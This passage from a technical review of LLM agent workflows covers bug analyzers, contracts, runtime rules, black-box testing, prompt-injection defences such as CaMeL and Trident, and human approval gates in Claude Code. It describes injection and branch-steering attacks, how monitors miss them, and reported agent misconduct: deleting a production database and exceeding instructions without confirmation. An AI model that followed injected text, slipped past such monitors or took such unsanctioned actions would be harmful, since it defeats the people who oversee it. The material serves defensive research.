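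Anhaia recommends limits that work during the run: a cap on model calls, a budget for each conversation, and an alarm when an agent sends the same tool input twice. The alarm compares exact inputs, so it would miss a slightly reworded question, but the cap and the budget would still apply.

The size of the bill is doubtful. The weekly costs in Anhaia's account ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), the story comes from GetOnStack, which told it while promoting its own product for running agents. Two agents can easily get stuck this way, whatever the exact sum.

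### One set of rules for several frameworks

The same mistake looks different in Python code and in a file from a visual editor. APSIS therefore translates each workflow into a common form before checking it. This form lists each step and its type, the edges, the shared fields, and labels for behaviour, such as whether an input is mandatory. It also records how the framework schedules steps, because that determines which can run at the same time. Chen and colleagues wrote translators for six frameworks, covering more than 150 commands and node types.

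The result is a list of facts, such as "the date call writes to the field 'eligible'". Twelve detectors then search the list for harmful combinations. In simplified form, the rule for lost updates is

bug(c) ⇐ overwrites(c), writes(u, c), writes(v, c), concurrent(u, v)

A field has a bug if new values overwrite old ones and two steps that may run at the same time both write to it. The rule treats two steps as concurrent if the workflow graph has no path between them in either direction. It would find the planted eligibility error and identify the field to repair. On its own, though, it could raise false alarms, because it also treats two alternative branches as concurrent even though only one of them runs.

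Sometimes a translator can't determine where an edge leads, because the program computes the destination only during the run. APSIS then assumes the edge is unsafe, which favours false alarms over missed bugs.

Checks for design errors in workflows are older than language models. By the late 1990s, researchers on business workflows had defined a process as "sound" if every case can finish, every case that finishes does so properly, and every task can run in at least one case. Designers of those workflows wrote down the possible next steps and exit conditions in advance, but a language model may choose them during the run, and it may name a step that doesn't exist.

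### What APSIS found and missed

Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 bugs from their collection. For each bug, they ran it on both the faulty workflow and the repaired version that the maintainers had accepted. A perfect analyzer would flag every faulty version and none of the repaired ones.

| Method | Faulty workflows flagged | Repaired workflows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
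| CodeQL, a general code analyzer | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

APSIS flagged 113 faulty workflows and 11 repaired ones, so 91% of its warnings were right. It took less than a second for a typical workflow. DeepSeek-V4 flagged slightly more of the bugs, but it also flagged two-thirds of the repaired workflows. When the three models also had to name the right bug category, they found only 39% to 44% of the bugs. They worked from source code without comments and had no tools, and newer models may do better.

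The 91% precision would be lower in practice, because half of the test workflows were faulty. If 100 out of 1,000 workflows had a bug and the error rates stayed the same, APSIS would give 84 correct warnings and 73 false ones. These 157 warnings would still be few enough to check by hand.

APSIS missed 22 bugs. Eight of these were in LangGraph, about a quarter of the LangGraph bugs tested. It did worst on stalled or endless runs and on corrupted shared state, missing 19% of the bugs in each category. Chen and colleagues don't explain the misses, so a developer can't tell which designs need a closer look. They also don't say whether the 135 test cases include any of the 31 reports the categories are based on, an overlap that would make the test easier.

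With only the rules about the graph's shape, APSIS found half of the bugs. The rules that use behaviour labels found 46 more, mostly stalled or endless runs (detection rose from 24% to 81%) and corrupted shared state (from 31% to 81%). Half is more than expected if only a quarter of bugs are visible in the shape. This may be because a bug counted as found whichever rule flagged it, so a rule about shape could get credit for a bug in behaviour.

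The best evidence that APSIS is useful comes from outside the test, in more than 40 open-source projects where it found 36 previously unreported bugs. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One bug was in an example that NVIDIA supplies for developers to build on. Several steps summarized parts of a batch at the same time and wrote to a list without a reducer, so the workflow failed only on batches large enough to need parallel steps. In another project, OctoBot, an approval could resume the wrong run. In the shop, the same bug could let a supervisor's approval of a $240 grinder release someone else's $900 mixer. Chen and colleagues don't report how many false warnings they discarded in these projects.

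The two rules the paper describes for the order of approvals also don't catch missing approvals. One flags an approval that comes before any model has done any work, and the other flags two approvals in a row with no branch between them. Neither would flag the shop's workflow if it left out the supervisor, even though the paper cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database with no confirmation step.

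### Proving that the steps fit together

APSIS looks for known kinds of error, so a clean result doesn't prove that a workflow is right. Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026), in *GraphFlow*, want to supply proofs, based on written contracts. A contract states what must be true before a node runs (its precondition) and what must be true afterwards (its postcondition). For every edge from node u to node v, a proof checker has to confirm that

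postcondition(u) ⇒ precondition(v)

Suppose the refund node's precondition is "the price is at most $200, or a person has approved". The direct route from the amount check guarantees a price of at most $200, which satisfies the precondition. If a developer raises the limit in the amount check to $300 but forgets to update the precondition, the direct route would allow a $250 refund that no one has approved. The proof that the route satisfies the precondition then fails, and the system rejects the graph.

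The central theorem states that if a workflow's precondition holds at the start and the workflow finishes, its postcondition holds at the end. It assumes that every action gives the same output for the same input and fulfils its own contract, and it doesn't show that the workflow will finish. It applies only to graphs without loops or parallel branches. The system treats the results of models, outside services and people as assumptions, and six of the seven nodes in the refund graph produce such results. The proof would apply to the amount check, but the judgement on the cracked hopper would remain an assumption.

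Morris and colleagues have specified this proof system but are still building it. They ran a year-long pilot at three clinics using an earlier prototype without proofs, so the pilot didn't test whether proofs reduce errors. It is evidence that clinics can run workflows from diagrams. Of 8,728 runs, 97.08% completed, but this rate reflects only one step, placing an order in the patient record system. One clinic had 182 of the 255 failures, which the team attributes to its complicated permissions.

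### Stopping a forbidden action during the run

A check can also run just before the agent acts. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the run, start a predefined action, or make the model reconsider.

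The shop could put its approval limit in such a rule instead of in the refund tool. The rule would still apply if an edge in the graph bypassed the supervisor, and evaluating it takes only a few milliseconds. However, the shop would discover the bad edge only when a customer's request followed it.

Wang and colleagues tested rules that they had written by hand:

- **Household robots:** The rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. The share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
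- **Driving:** The rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios.
- **Programming:** The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that an agent tried to run after risky instructions, or 79%. The reported figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent hadn't actually done what the instruction asked. The team judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless.

The team wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that an agent can be made to follow a rule, but not that a developer would think of the right rule in advance.

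Having a model write the rules saves work but introduces errors. When asked for a rule to prevent harmful spills, OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote one that banned all pouring, including watering plants. Its rule for protecting configuration files covered only the files named in its examples.

### Testing an agent from the outside

An auditor may have no access to the workflow graph. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that works entirely through the chat window. It first holds 12 to 16 conversations with the agent. A model labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and the tool builds a rough map of the hidden workflow by drawing an edge whenever one activity directly follows another.

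AgentEval then writes tests for the nodes on the map. Each test repeats the conversation up to a node and then gives an awkward input, such as answering "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. A separate model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent behaved correctly.

The tool found serious faults in four simulated customer service agents. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking as soon as the customer asked, without confirming, so the customer's next message withdrawing the request came too late. The telecom agent added data to a customer's line and charged $4 before answering a question about the price.

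With up to 50 of these tests per agent, AgentEval covered 39 to 46 different checkpoints on average. A model that wrote tests from the same conversations without the map covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer checkpoints. The smaller gains are well within the variation between repetitions, so the map clearly helped for some agents but may not have helped for all.

The reported false-alarm rates of 1% to 7% are probably too low. They rely on an auditing model with access to the agents' source code. The model judged that 150 of the failed runs had a real fault, but when Lin and colleagues checked these by hand, they agreed on only 86.

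In a test with deliberately planted faults, AgentEval detected 88% of the altered policy rules but only 59% of the faulty tools. Sometimes the agent ignored the faulty tool and worked out the right value from the conversation, so the customer saw nothing wrong. It is worse for the shop if the payment tool pays $420 while the agent tells the customer $240. The conversation then looks correct, so a test that checks only the conversation cannot find the error.

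### When the procedure itself is wrong

If a developer types the approval limit as $2,000 instead of $200, the nodes still fit together, so APSIS would not detect the mistake. GraphFlow's contracts or an AgentSpec rule would catch it if they contained the correct limit. AgentEval might detect it if it had explored the agent before the change. If it explored the agent afterwards, it would classify the missing approvals as normal, because it derives the expected behaviour from the agent's own replies.

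Suppose the shop's manager wrote $2,000 in the procedure by mistake, and everyone copied that figure into the graph, the contract and the rule. All three agree, so every check passes. The workflow would also pass ARTIC's validation, which compares it with its source text. Morris and colleagues list wrong or incomplete contracts among the failures that their system can't prevent.

None of these methods can infer what the shop wants from what it wrote down. The manager is more likely to spot the mistake in a concrete case than in a diagram, for example when asked whether a $1,500 refund should go out without anyone reviewing it.

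## Handling unexpected requests, failed tools and hostile text

Even a correct procedure doesn't cover every event. While the refund for the cracked grinder waits for the supervisor, the customer may ask for something else, the payment service may go down, or a message may contain text intended to take control of the model. The refund graph has no edge for any of these events.

| Event | Fixed graph | Agent with the procedure in its prompt | Compromise |
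|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for something else | Has no node for the request | Can respond at once, but may lose its place or skip a check | The model proposes the next step, and code rejects it if a required step is missing |
| A tool fails or the facts change | Stops, or follows a branch that somebody wrote in advance | Can try another route, but may carry on as if the tool had worked | The run may return to earlier steps |
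| A message contains orders for the model | Gains no new steps, but a false value can select the wrong branch | May call any tool it has | The system fixes the plan before reading the message, and the model that reads it can't act |

### A request that the graph doesn't cover

Suppose the grinder customer has also ordered a kettle. During the pause for approval, the customer writes that they have moved and want the kettle sent to their new address.

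No node in the refund graph reads messages at that point. The runtime could hold the message until the run ends, but the kettle may have shipped by then. It could also start a second refund run, which would find no complaint in the message and refuse a refund, even though the message didn't ask for one. An agent with the procedure in its prompt and a tool for changing addresses could change the address immediately. But it would have to remember that the refund still needs approval, and not mistake the customer's "yes, that's right" about the address for the supervisor's approval.

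The shop could add a node for other requests, which a run can enter from any pause and which returns the run to the same pause. Code can then use the list of what each step reads to work out which steps to repeat. No refund step reads the delivery address, so after an address change the refund continues where it stopped. If the customer instead corrects the order number from 4471 to 4417, the run has to go back to the order lookup and ask for approval again, because the supervisor was looking at the wrong item. The address change needs its own identity check, since a thief could use it to redirect the parcel.

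In *FlowAgent*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe out-of-workflow requests, such as when a customer changes or cancels a request, jumps ahead or back in the procedure, or avoids the agent's question. They point out that a fixed graph needs many extra edges to handle these requests, because a customer can interrupt at almost any node.

FlowAgent instead uses a procedure language in which each step lists the steps that must come before it. In a hospital booking, the agent must check the hospital before the department, and the department before it looks for appointments. A step for answering unrelated questions has no requirements, so the agent can take it at any time. The model receives the rest of the procedure as a mixture of ordinary language and pseudocode.

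The model proposes each step, and code intervenes before and after. Beforehand, a controller gives the model a list of steps that aren't available yet. The model may still propose one of these, so a second controller rejects any step with unmet requirements and lets the model try again. For example, the agent can't report the result of a booking it hasn't made, even if a patient asks for it.

A requirement of this kind seems to record only that a check ran, not what it covered. In the paper's example, a patient switches from Hospital A to Hospital B. The model checks Hospital B, but the earlier check of Hospital A would also have met the requirement. The same gap in the refund procedure would let an approval for order 4471 release the money for order 4417.

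Shi and colleagues tested FlowAgent with GPT-4o on two public dialogue datasets, STAR and SGD, and one of their own. A second model played the user, and a third judged whether the user's main goals were met. The table compares FlowAgent with the best result among three agents that had the procedure in their prompts.

| Conversations that succeeded | FlowAgent, ordinary requests | Best prompt agent, ordinary requests | FlowAgent, with unexpected requests | Best prompt agent, with unexpected requests |
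|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | 67.7% | 62.5% | 32.0% | 18.2% |
| STAR | 42.8% | 40.2% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| SGD | 32.8% | 34.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% |

FlowAgent's advantage is clearest when users depart from the procedure. The paper calls its decline under these conditions slight, but its success rate fell by more than half on all three datasets. The agents still completed 75%, 52% and 57% of the subtasks, so many of the failed conversations were partly completed. Removing the controllers lowered FlowAgent's success. The test used old models. It also included no competing agent that ran a fixed graph, so it can't show how much compliance FlowAgent gives up for its flexibility.

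Later designs also use code or a second model to supervise a flexible agent. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that FlowAgent was not evaluated as a safeguard against agents breaking policy. In PolicyGuide, a separate verifier tracks the workflow and tells the agent how to make up for unmet steps. Its tests include manipulative users. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) includes a "reflection node" in its flowcharts, where the agent reassesses the conversation and recovers from errors.

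Sometimes no workflow fits the request. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes a library of vetted workflows, with a team of software-writing agents that can produce new ones. A user whose request matches nothing in the library has to wait for the agents to write a new workflow. Chaining existing workflows covers more requests, but two workflows that are safe separately may not be safe together, and the vetting may not have covered the combination.

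### When a tool fails or the facts change

A graph can at least help an agent stop in the right place. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra et al., 2026) tested this in 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. For the other, code selected each node and gave the model only that node's instructions and tools. A conversation scored zero if the sequence of tool calls was wrong. Otherwise, its score was the share of parameter values that were correct.

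When everything worked, GPT-4o scored 0.87 both with the procedure in its prompt and with the graph. When a tool failed, it scored 0.51 with the prompt and 0.86 with the graph. When the customer couldn't supply a required detail, it scored 0.31 with the prompt and 0.53 with the graph. The agent with the full prompt often went on to later steps despite the failure. These models are old too, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer ones handle most tool faults well.

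The test rewards an agent for stopping, because the correct sequence leaves out every call that depends on the failed one, but the customer still has no refund. Retrying the same node may fix a brief fault. If the payment service is down all day, the run needs another route, such as a fallback branch that offers store credit.

Fallback branches make a graph much larger. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote complete plans for desktop tasks before it saw the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of the nodes were fallbacks that a given run never used. These plans completed 58.3% of 60 tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 18.3% for plans written from a generic prompt. The prompt for the more successful plans also contained other advice on using a computer, so the fallbacks may not explain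 the whole gain.

#### Returning to any step

A fallback helps only with problems that someone foresaw. Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a graph with an edge from every step to every other step. After each step, a model reviews progress against written criteria for each possible move, such as returning to the search if a check fails. They compared this graph with a free reason-and-act agent and with a more restricted graph, in which a run could only repeat the current step, move forward or stop.

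GPT-4o mini played all the roles. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of tool calls in a successful run.

| Task | Free agent | Repeat or move forward | Any step, new graph for each task | Any step, one graph for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, shorter recipes | 94.3% (7) | 88.0% (12) | 85.2% (11) | 93.9% (9) |
| Crafting game, longer recipes | 82.5% (16) | 61.0% (26) | 50.4% (22) | 71.5% (22) |
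| Household game | 33.8% (13) | 44.3% (35) | 58.2% (30) | 56.7% (29) |
| Financial research | 12.4% (3) | 10.5% (3) | 14.3% (5) | 15.2% (6) |

The extra freedom helped in the household game, where agents often have to search for objects more than once. In the crafting game, where one item is needed to make the next, it mostly added work. The differences in financial research were too small to mean much. The harder problem there was probably finding and interpreting the evidence, which going back to an earlier step doesn't solve.

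The free agent could also go back at any time, so permission to return can't by itself explain the gain in the household game. The restricted graph, which had explicit steps and progress reviews, gained 10.5 percentage points over the free agent. Allowing a move to any step added another 12 to 14 points. Both graphs more than doubled the number of tool calls in a successful run.

In another test, Gharzeddine and Saab sent the run to a random different step half the time, though such jumps are a poor imitation of real faults. Agents using one graph for all tasks kept 96% of their original success on the shorter recipes and 94% on the longer ones, while those using a new graph for each task kept 59% and 34%, perhaps because its more specific criteria didn't fit a run that had left the expected route. But in the household game, agents kept more of their success with the task-specific graph (87%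 against 77%).

Gharzeddine and Saab chose a weak model because stronger ones solve too many of the tasks to show a difference, so newer agents may gain less. They recommend the fully connected graph for learning which moves are useful, and a sparser one for deployment. Fully connecting the refund graph would add an edge from the policy judgement straight to the refund. The shop could instead let the agent return to any earlier step and keep the conditions on every forward edge.

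#### Changing the graph itself

In a fully connected graph, a run can move from any step to any other, but it can't change which steps are available. In SemaClaw, by Zhu and colleagues, a model creates a new graph for each task, and an ordinary scheduler then executes it. The model can adapt the steps to the request only before the run starts.

*A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes CUGA FLO, a system that can change a workflow while it is running. A model proposes the change, such as bypassing several steps when a compliance condition holds, and the workflow engine makes it. The engine continues from the right place without repeating finished nodes, and the system logs every departure from the original workflow. A policy controls which changes are possible, so someone has to decide in advance which steps a run may never skip.

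### Text that tries to give orders

Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or other content that a model follows as if its user had written it. It is especially dangerous for an agent that has a refund procedure in its prompt, because the same model reads the customer's message and can issue refunds.

In the refund graph, hostile text can't add a step or move the payment ahead of the checks, but it can still make the model accept a claim that breaks the policy, which is enough to release a small refund.

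*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss would plan two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change the email's text, which comes from the calendar.

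If a plan branches on what a model sees, false information can send the run down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screen with the underlying page data and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw, but neither defence stopped it reliably. A customer can steer the refund graph in the same way by lying about a cracked hopper, without any hidden instructions.

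#### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds checks on the data. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second model without tools processes the untrusted content. An interpreter runs the plan, records the origin of each value and applies security rules before every tool call.

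For the shop, a rule could require the refund tool to take the payment account from the order record. The refund could then never go to an account number taken from the customer's message. But checking where data came from doesn't show whether it is true. The judgement about the hopper has to depend on what the customer wrote, so a rule based on origin would have to accept that judgement or block every refund. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

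### Agents that read and agents that act

A simpler safeguard is to bar agents that read public content from taking high-privilege actions. These agents pass information to other agents, which act on it. Anthropic calls this pattern "quarantine" and suggests it for sorting support requests and bug reports.

This separation isn't enough if the reader passes its findings on as free text, because an injected instruction can survive in a summary and reach the agent that has the tools. The shop's reader should therefore return only an order number, a complaint type from a fixed list and a date, and code should reject anything else.

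Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file may be wrongly classified as an invoice, but it can't affect how other files are classified. When the result has to be text, the model that chooses the actions can receive a placeholder for it. That model decides where the text goes without reading it, and ordinary code inserts the text when the tool runs.

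A runtime can also withdraw an agent's tools partway through a run. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for agents with a fixed plan. If, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the runtime permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call, then an injection can't leak anything the plan wouldn't already reveal. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one call and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the runtime's responses. It covers only leaks and doesn't rule out harmful actions such as a wrong payment.

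The tools have to be withdrawn by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, and after that the plan can't use them either. The refund graph starts by reading the customer's message, so withdrawing the refund tool at that point would prevent every refund.

### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance. Two later teams ran CaMeL themselves and found a much larger loss in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design.

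*Trident* (2026) includes an agent without any defence, which makes the loss easier to measure. It also introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in which the agent nearly always has to read untrusted content to find out what to do. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| | No defence | CaMeL | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 82.5% | 42.3% | 68.0% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 34.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
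| ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | 20.2% | 9.8% | 54.2% |
| ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | 68.1% | 0% | 4.1% |

Both teams were promoting competing systems, but they agree that CaMeL blocks attacks and fails many ordinary tasks. In nearly half of the 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL's rules denied a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data. The comparison favours Trident in one respect, because Trident's figures assume the user grants every request for an exception, whereas a denial ends a CaMeL run.

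The benefit of a defense also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without a defense, so CaMeL had no security benefit there, but it lowered the completion rate from 86.6% to 46.4%. On ReplanInject, however, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against the same undefended model. A model that resists the attacks in one benchmark may still be vulnerable to attacks that look more like part of its task.

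For desktop tasks, Foerster and colleagues say that their version of CaMeL retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when given five attempts at each of 109 tasks. These appear to be the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With one attempt per task, the figure is 28%. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents. Protecting each agent separately substantially reduced the number of tasks completed, and protecting the communication between them usually reduced it further, but by less.

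#### Letting some information through

Trident recovers part of the loss by letting untrusted content influence the plan in small, measured amounts. Its planning model never reads the content. It sends questions to a second model, which reads the content but has no tools and must choose from a fixed set of answers. A third model writes the rules for the run using only trusted information, and ordinary code enforces them.

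The system deducts each answer from a budget measured in bits. A question with n possible answers uses log₂ n bits, so a yes or no uses one bit and a choice among three suppliers uses about 1.58. If an attacker can influence b bits in total, the content can produce at most 2^b different runs. This guarantee is weak at realistic budgets, because even 24 bits, near the low end of what typical ReplanInject tasks needed, allows almost 17 million different runs. The main experiments also set the budgets too high to have any effect, so the protection came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user.

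Even so, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks in which the content determined which actions to take. It also cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, compared with at most $0.05 without a defence. When users could approve exceptions, FIDES, another design that labels data by trust, completed 75.2% of attacked runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 64.4% for Trident, but it asked for approval more often.

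Three of the tasks consisted of little more than an instruction to do what an email said. When the user granted every request, between 14% and 28% of attacks on these tasks succeeded against Trident, depending on the model. An injected instruction in such an email looks like the instructions the user wanted the agent to follow, and no rule written beforehand can always separate the two.

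## Keeping people in control of a run

A workflow can leave the decision to a person when no rule can separate a request from an attack. People can also read the script and limit its tools beforehand, then check the trace and reverse mistakes afterward. Claude Code has controls for all of these stages, but its usual settings skip some of them.

### Before the run: who sees the script

Suppose Claude has written the shop's script for 300 refund requests. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a launch prompt may appear before the script runs. The prompt lists the planned phases and lets the user start the run, read the raw script or cancel. Whether it appears depends on the session's permission mode, which determines which actions need approval.

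| Session | When the launch prompt appears |
|---|---|
| Manual approval, or automatic approval of file edits only | Before every run, unless the user chose "don't ask again" for that workflow |
| Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions | Before the first workflow only |
| Auto mode with "ultracode" on, a setting that makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task | Never |
| Bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks | Never |
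| Non-interactive runs and programs built on Anthropic's Agent SDK | Never, though permission rules still determine whether the workflow may start |

The auto mode row affects the most people, because Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In that mode, one approval also covers later workflows, so if the supervisor approves a harmless audit on Monday, a new script that pays refunds can start on Friday without a launch prompt.

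"Don't ask again" covers much less. It applies to one named workflow in one project, and Claude Code offers it only for workflows that are built in, come from a plugin or were saved earlier, not for a script Claude has just written. The documentation ties the permission to a name and a folder but doesn't mention the script's contents, so the shop shouldn't count on a new prompt if a colleague edits `/batch-refunds`. It should review changes to saved scripts as it would changes to its payment software.

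The list of phases is also a weak basis for approval, because the phase titles come from the script itself. A phase called "Check amounts" might not compare any amounts, and a reviewer has to open the script to find out.

### Limits on tools, credentials and spending

Limiting a script's tools reduces the damage it can do if nobody has read it. In Claude Code, an allow rule approves a tool in advance, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Ask and deny rules apply even in bypass mode. The shop could allow order lookups, ask before each refund, and deny any command that deletes customer records. A workflow's subagents follow the same rules as the session that started it.

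Anthropic suggests adding the tools a long run needs to the allow rules beforehand, so that the run doesn't stop for prompts. This is sensible for tools that read files, but for a tool that issues refunds, it would remove the only review. Users often write rules that are far too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules approved a whole programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

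Permission rules limit the agent's tools, while a credential limits what an outside service will accept from the agent. If the shop's payment key can issue refunds only up to $200, and the agent can't reach any other key, a larger refund fails even if the agent gets around the rules.

Budgets limit how much a mistake can consume. A Claude Code workflow can start at most 1,000 agents in one run. At an assumed 30,000 tokens each, that is 30 million tokens, so the cap stops an endless loop but still allows an expensive script. A separate size guideline, by default fewer than ten agents on most plans, is only advice to the model. Reaching a subscription's usage limit may not end a run either, because in an interactive session the run can wait for the limit to reset and then continue on its own.

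None of these budgets counts refunds. The shop also needs a daily limit in the payment tool, because a script with the wrong policy can pay out thousands of dollars while using very few tokens.

### During the run: signing off, watching and stopping

A running Claude Code workflow pauses on its own only when an agent needs permission for a tool or the workflow reaches a usage limit, so it can't stop for the supervisor to check its results. For a sign-off between stages, Anthropic recommends making each stage a separate workflow.

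For the 300 refunds, the first workflow would judge every request and produce a list of proposed payments. The supervisor would correct the list, and the second workflow would take it as input. Code in the second workflow should check each payment against the list so that an agent can't change an amount after approval. The shop could instead set an ask rule on the refund tool, but the supervisor would have to answer up to 300 separate prompts without seeing the whole batch.

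A progress view shows each phase and its agents. Opening an agent shows its prompt, recent tool calls and result. The user can pause the run, restart or stop a single agent, or stop everything. Stopping one agent in a fan-out leaves a gap in the results, just as a failure does.

Stopping a run does not undo what its agents have already done. By default, up to 16 agents work at the same time. If a run has 300 refunds to issue and each takes a minute, it finishes in about 19 minutes. If a supervisor notices a mistake after five minutes, about 80 customers already have their money. Some agents' processes may also keep running after a stop. The run stays visible until they end, and a second stop signals them again. Turning workflows off in the settings does not affect a run that has already started.

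A progress view is suitable when the work is slow and someone can reverse any mistakes. For fast or irreversible actions, the run has to wait for the person.

### Where to put approval gates

An approval gate is a point where the run waits until a person allows it to continue. Adding more gates doesn't always make a run safer, because each one takes some of the reviewer's attention.

Suppose the shop's agents ask for approval of 200 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible. Four of the 200 are wrong, and one of those four is irreversible. The shop could review all 200 actions or only the 20 irreversible ones.

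| What the reviewer does | Irreversible errors that get through per day | Reversible errors that get through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all 200 and catches half of the errors | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reviews the 20 irreversible actions and catches 90% | 0.1 | 3 |
| Reviews the 20 irreversible actions and still catches half | 0.5 | 3 |

Reviewing only 20 actions lets through more errors in total (3.1 a day instead of 2) but fewer irreversible ones. Each day, 1.5 more reversible errors and 0.4 fewer irreversible errors get through, so this policy is better if an irreversible error does more than 3.75 times as much harm as a reversible one (1.5 / 0.4).

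As the third row shows, if the reviewer is no more careful with 20 requests than with 200, the shop saves time but prevents no additional errors. Fewer gates do give the reviewer more time for each request. At 30 seconds each, 200 approvals take 100 minutes, which is enough time to spend five minutes on each of 20. The shop must also identify every irreversible action, because nobody will review one that is missing from the list.

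Irreversible actions seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined almost a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, mostly without knowing what the Anthropic customer's software did next, so the figure is only a rough guide. At that rate, a job with 1,000 tool calls would need about eight gates.

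Some companies already place gates this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, describes engineers who leave most actions to auto mode. One, at the software company Gusto, checks each call by hand when a session can change production systems. Another, at Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. A third, at the self-driving company Nuro, reads each code review before it goes to a colleague.

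A gate should come directly before the action it protects, once the run has collected what the person needs to know. A gate that comes too early produces the empty approval form described among the design errors. In the grinder example, the supervisor should see the order, the amount, the policy rule and the customer's photograph. If the screen shows only "eligible: yes", the supervisor can judge only the model's conclusion. The approval should apply only to that order and amount, so a change to either requires a new approval.

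### How often reviewers catch a bad action

The 50% and 90% in the shop's example are assumptions, and the measured rates are much lower. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 software testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were part of a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

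Anthropic reports that 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

At these rates, better placement of gates would barely help the shop. If its reviewer caught 17% of errors in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the other 150, 0.92 irreversible errors would get through per day. With only 20 gates and a catch rate of 17%, 0.83 would still get through, so reducing the number of prompts is worthwhile only if people then read them.

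The experiment probably understates what a careful supervisor can do. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. A supervisor who has to account for the money may read more closely. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from a long series of nearly identical prompts.

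Having the same testers review actions after the classifier would have added little. They caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the study, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He argues for keeping harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach.

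The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of critical infrastructure. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user.

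#### Approving less and interrupting more

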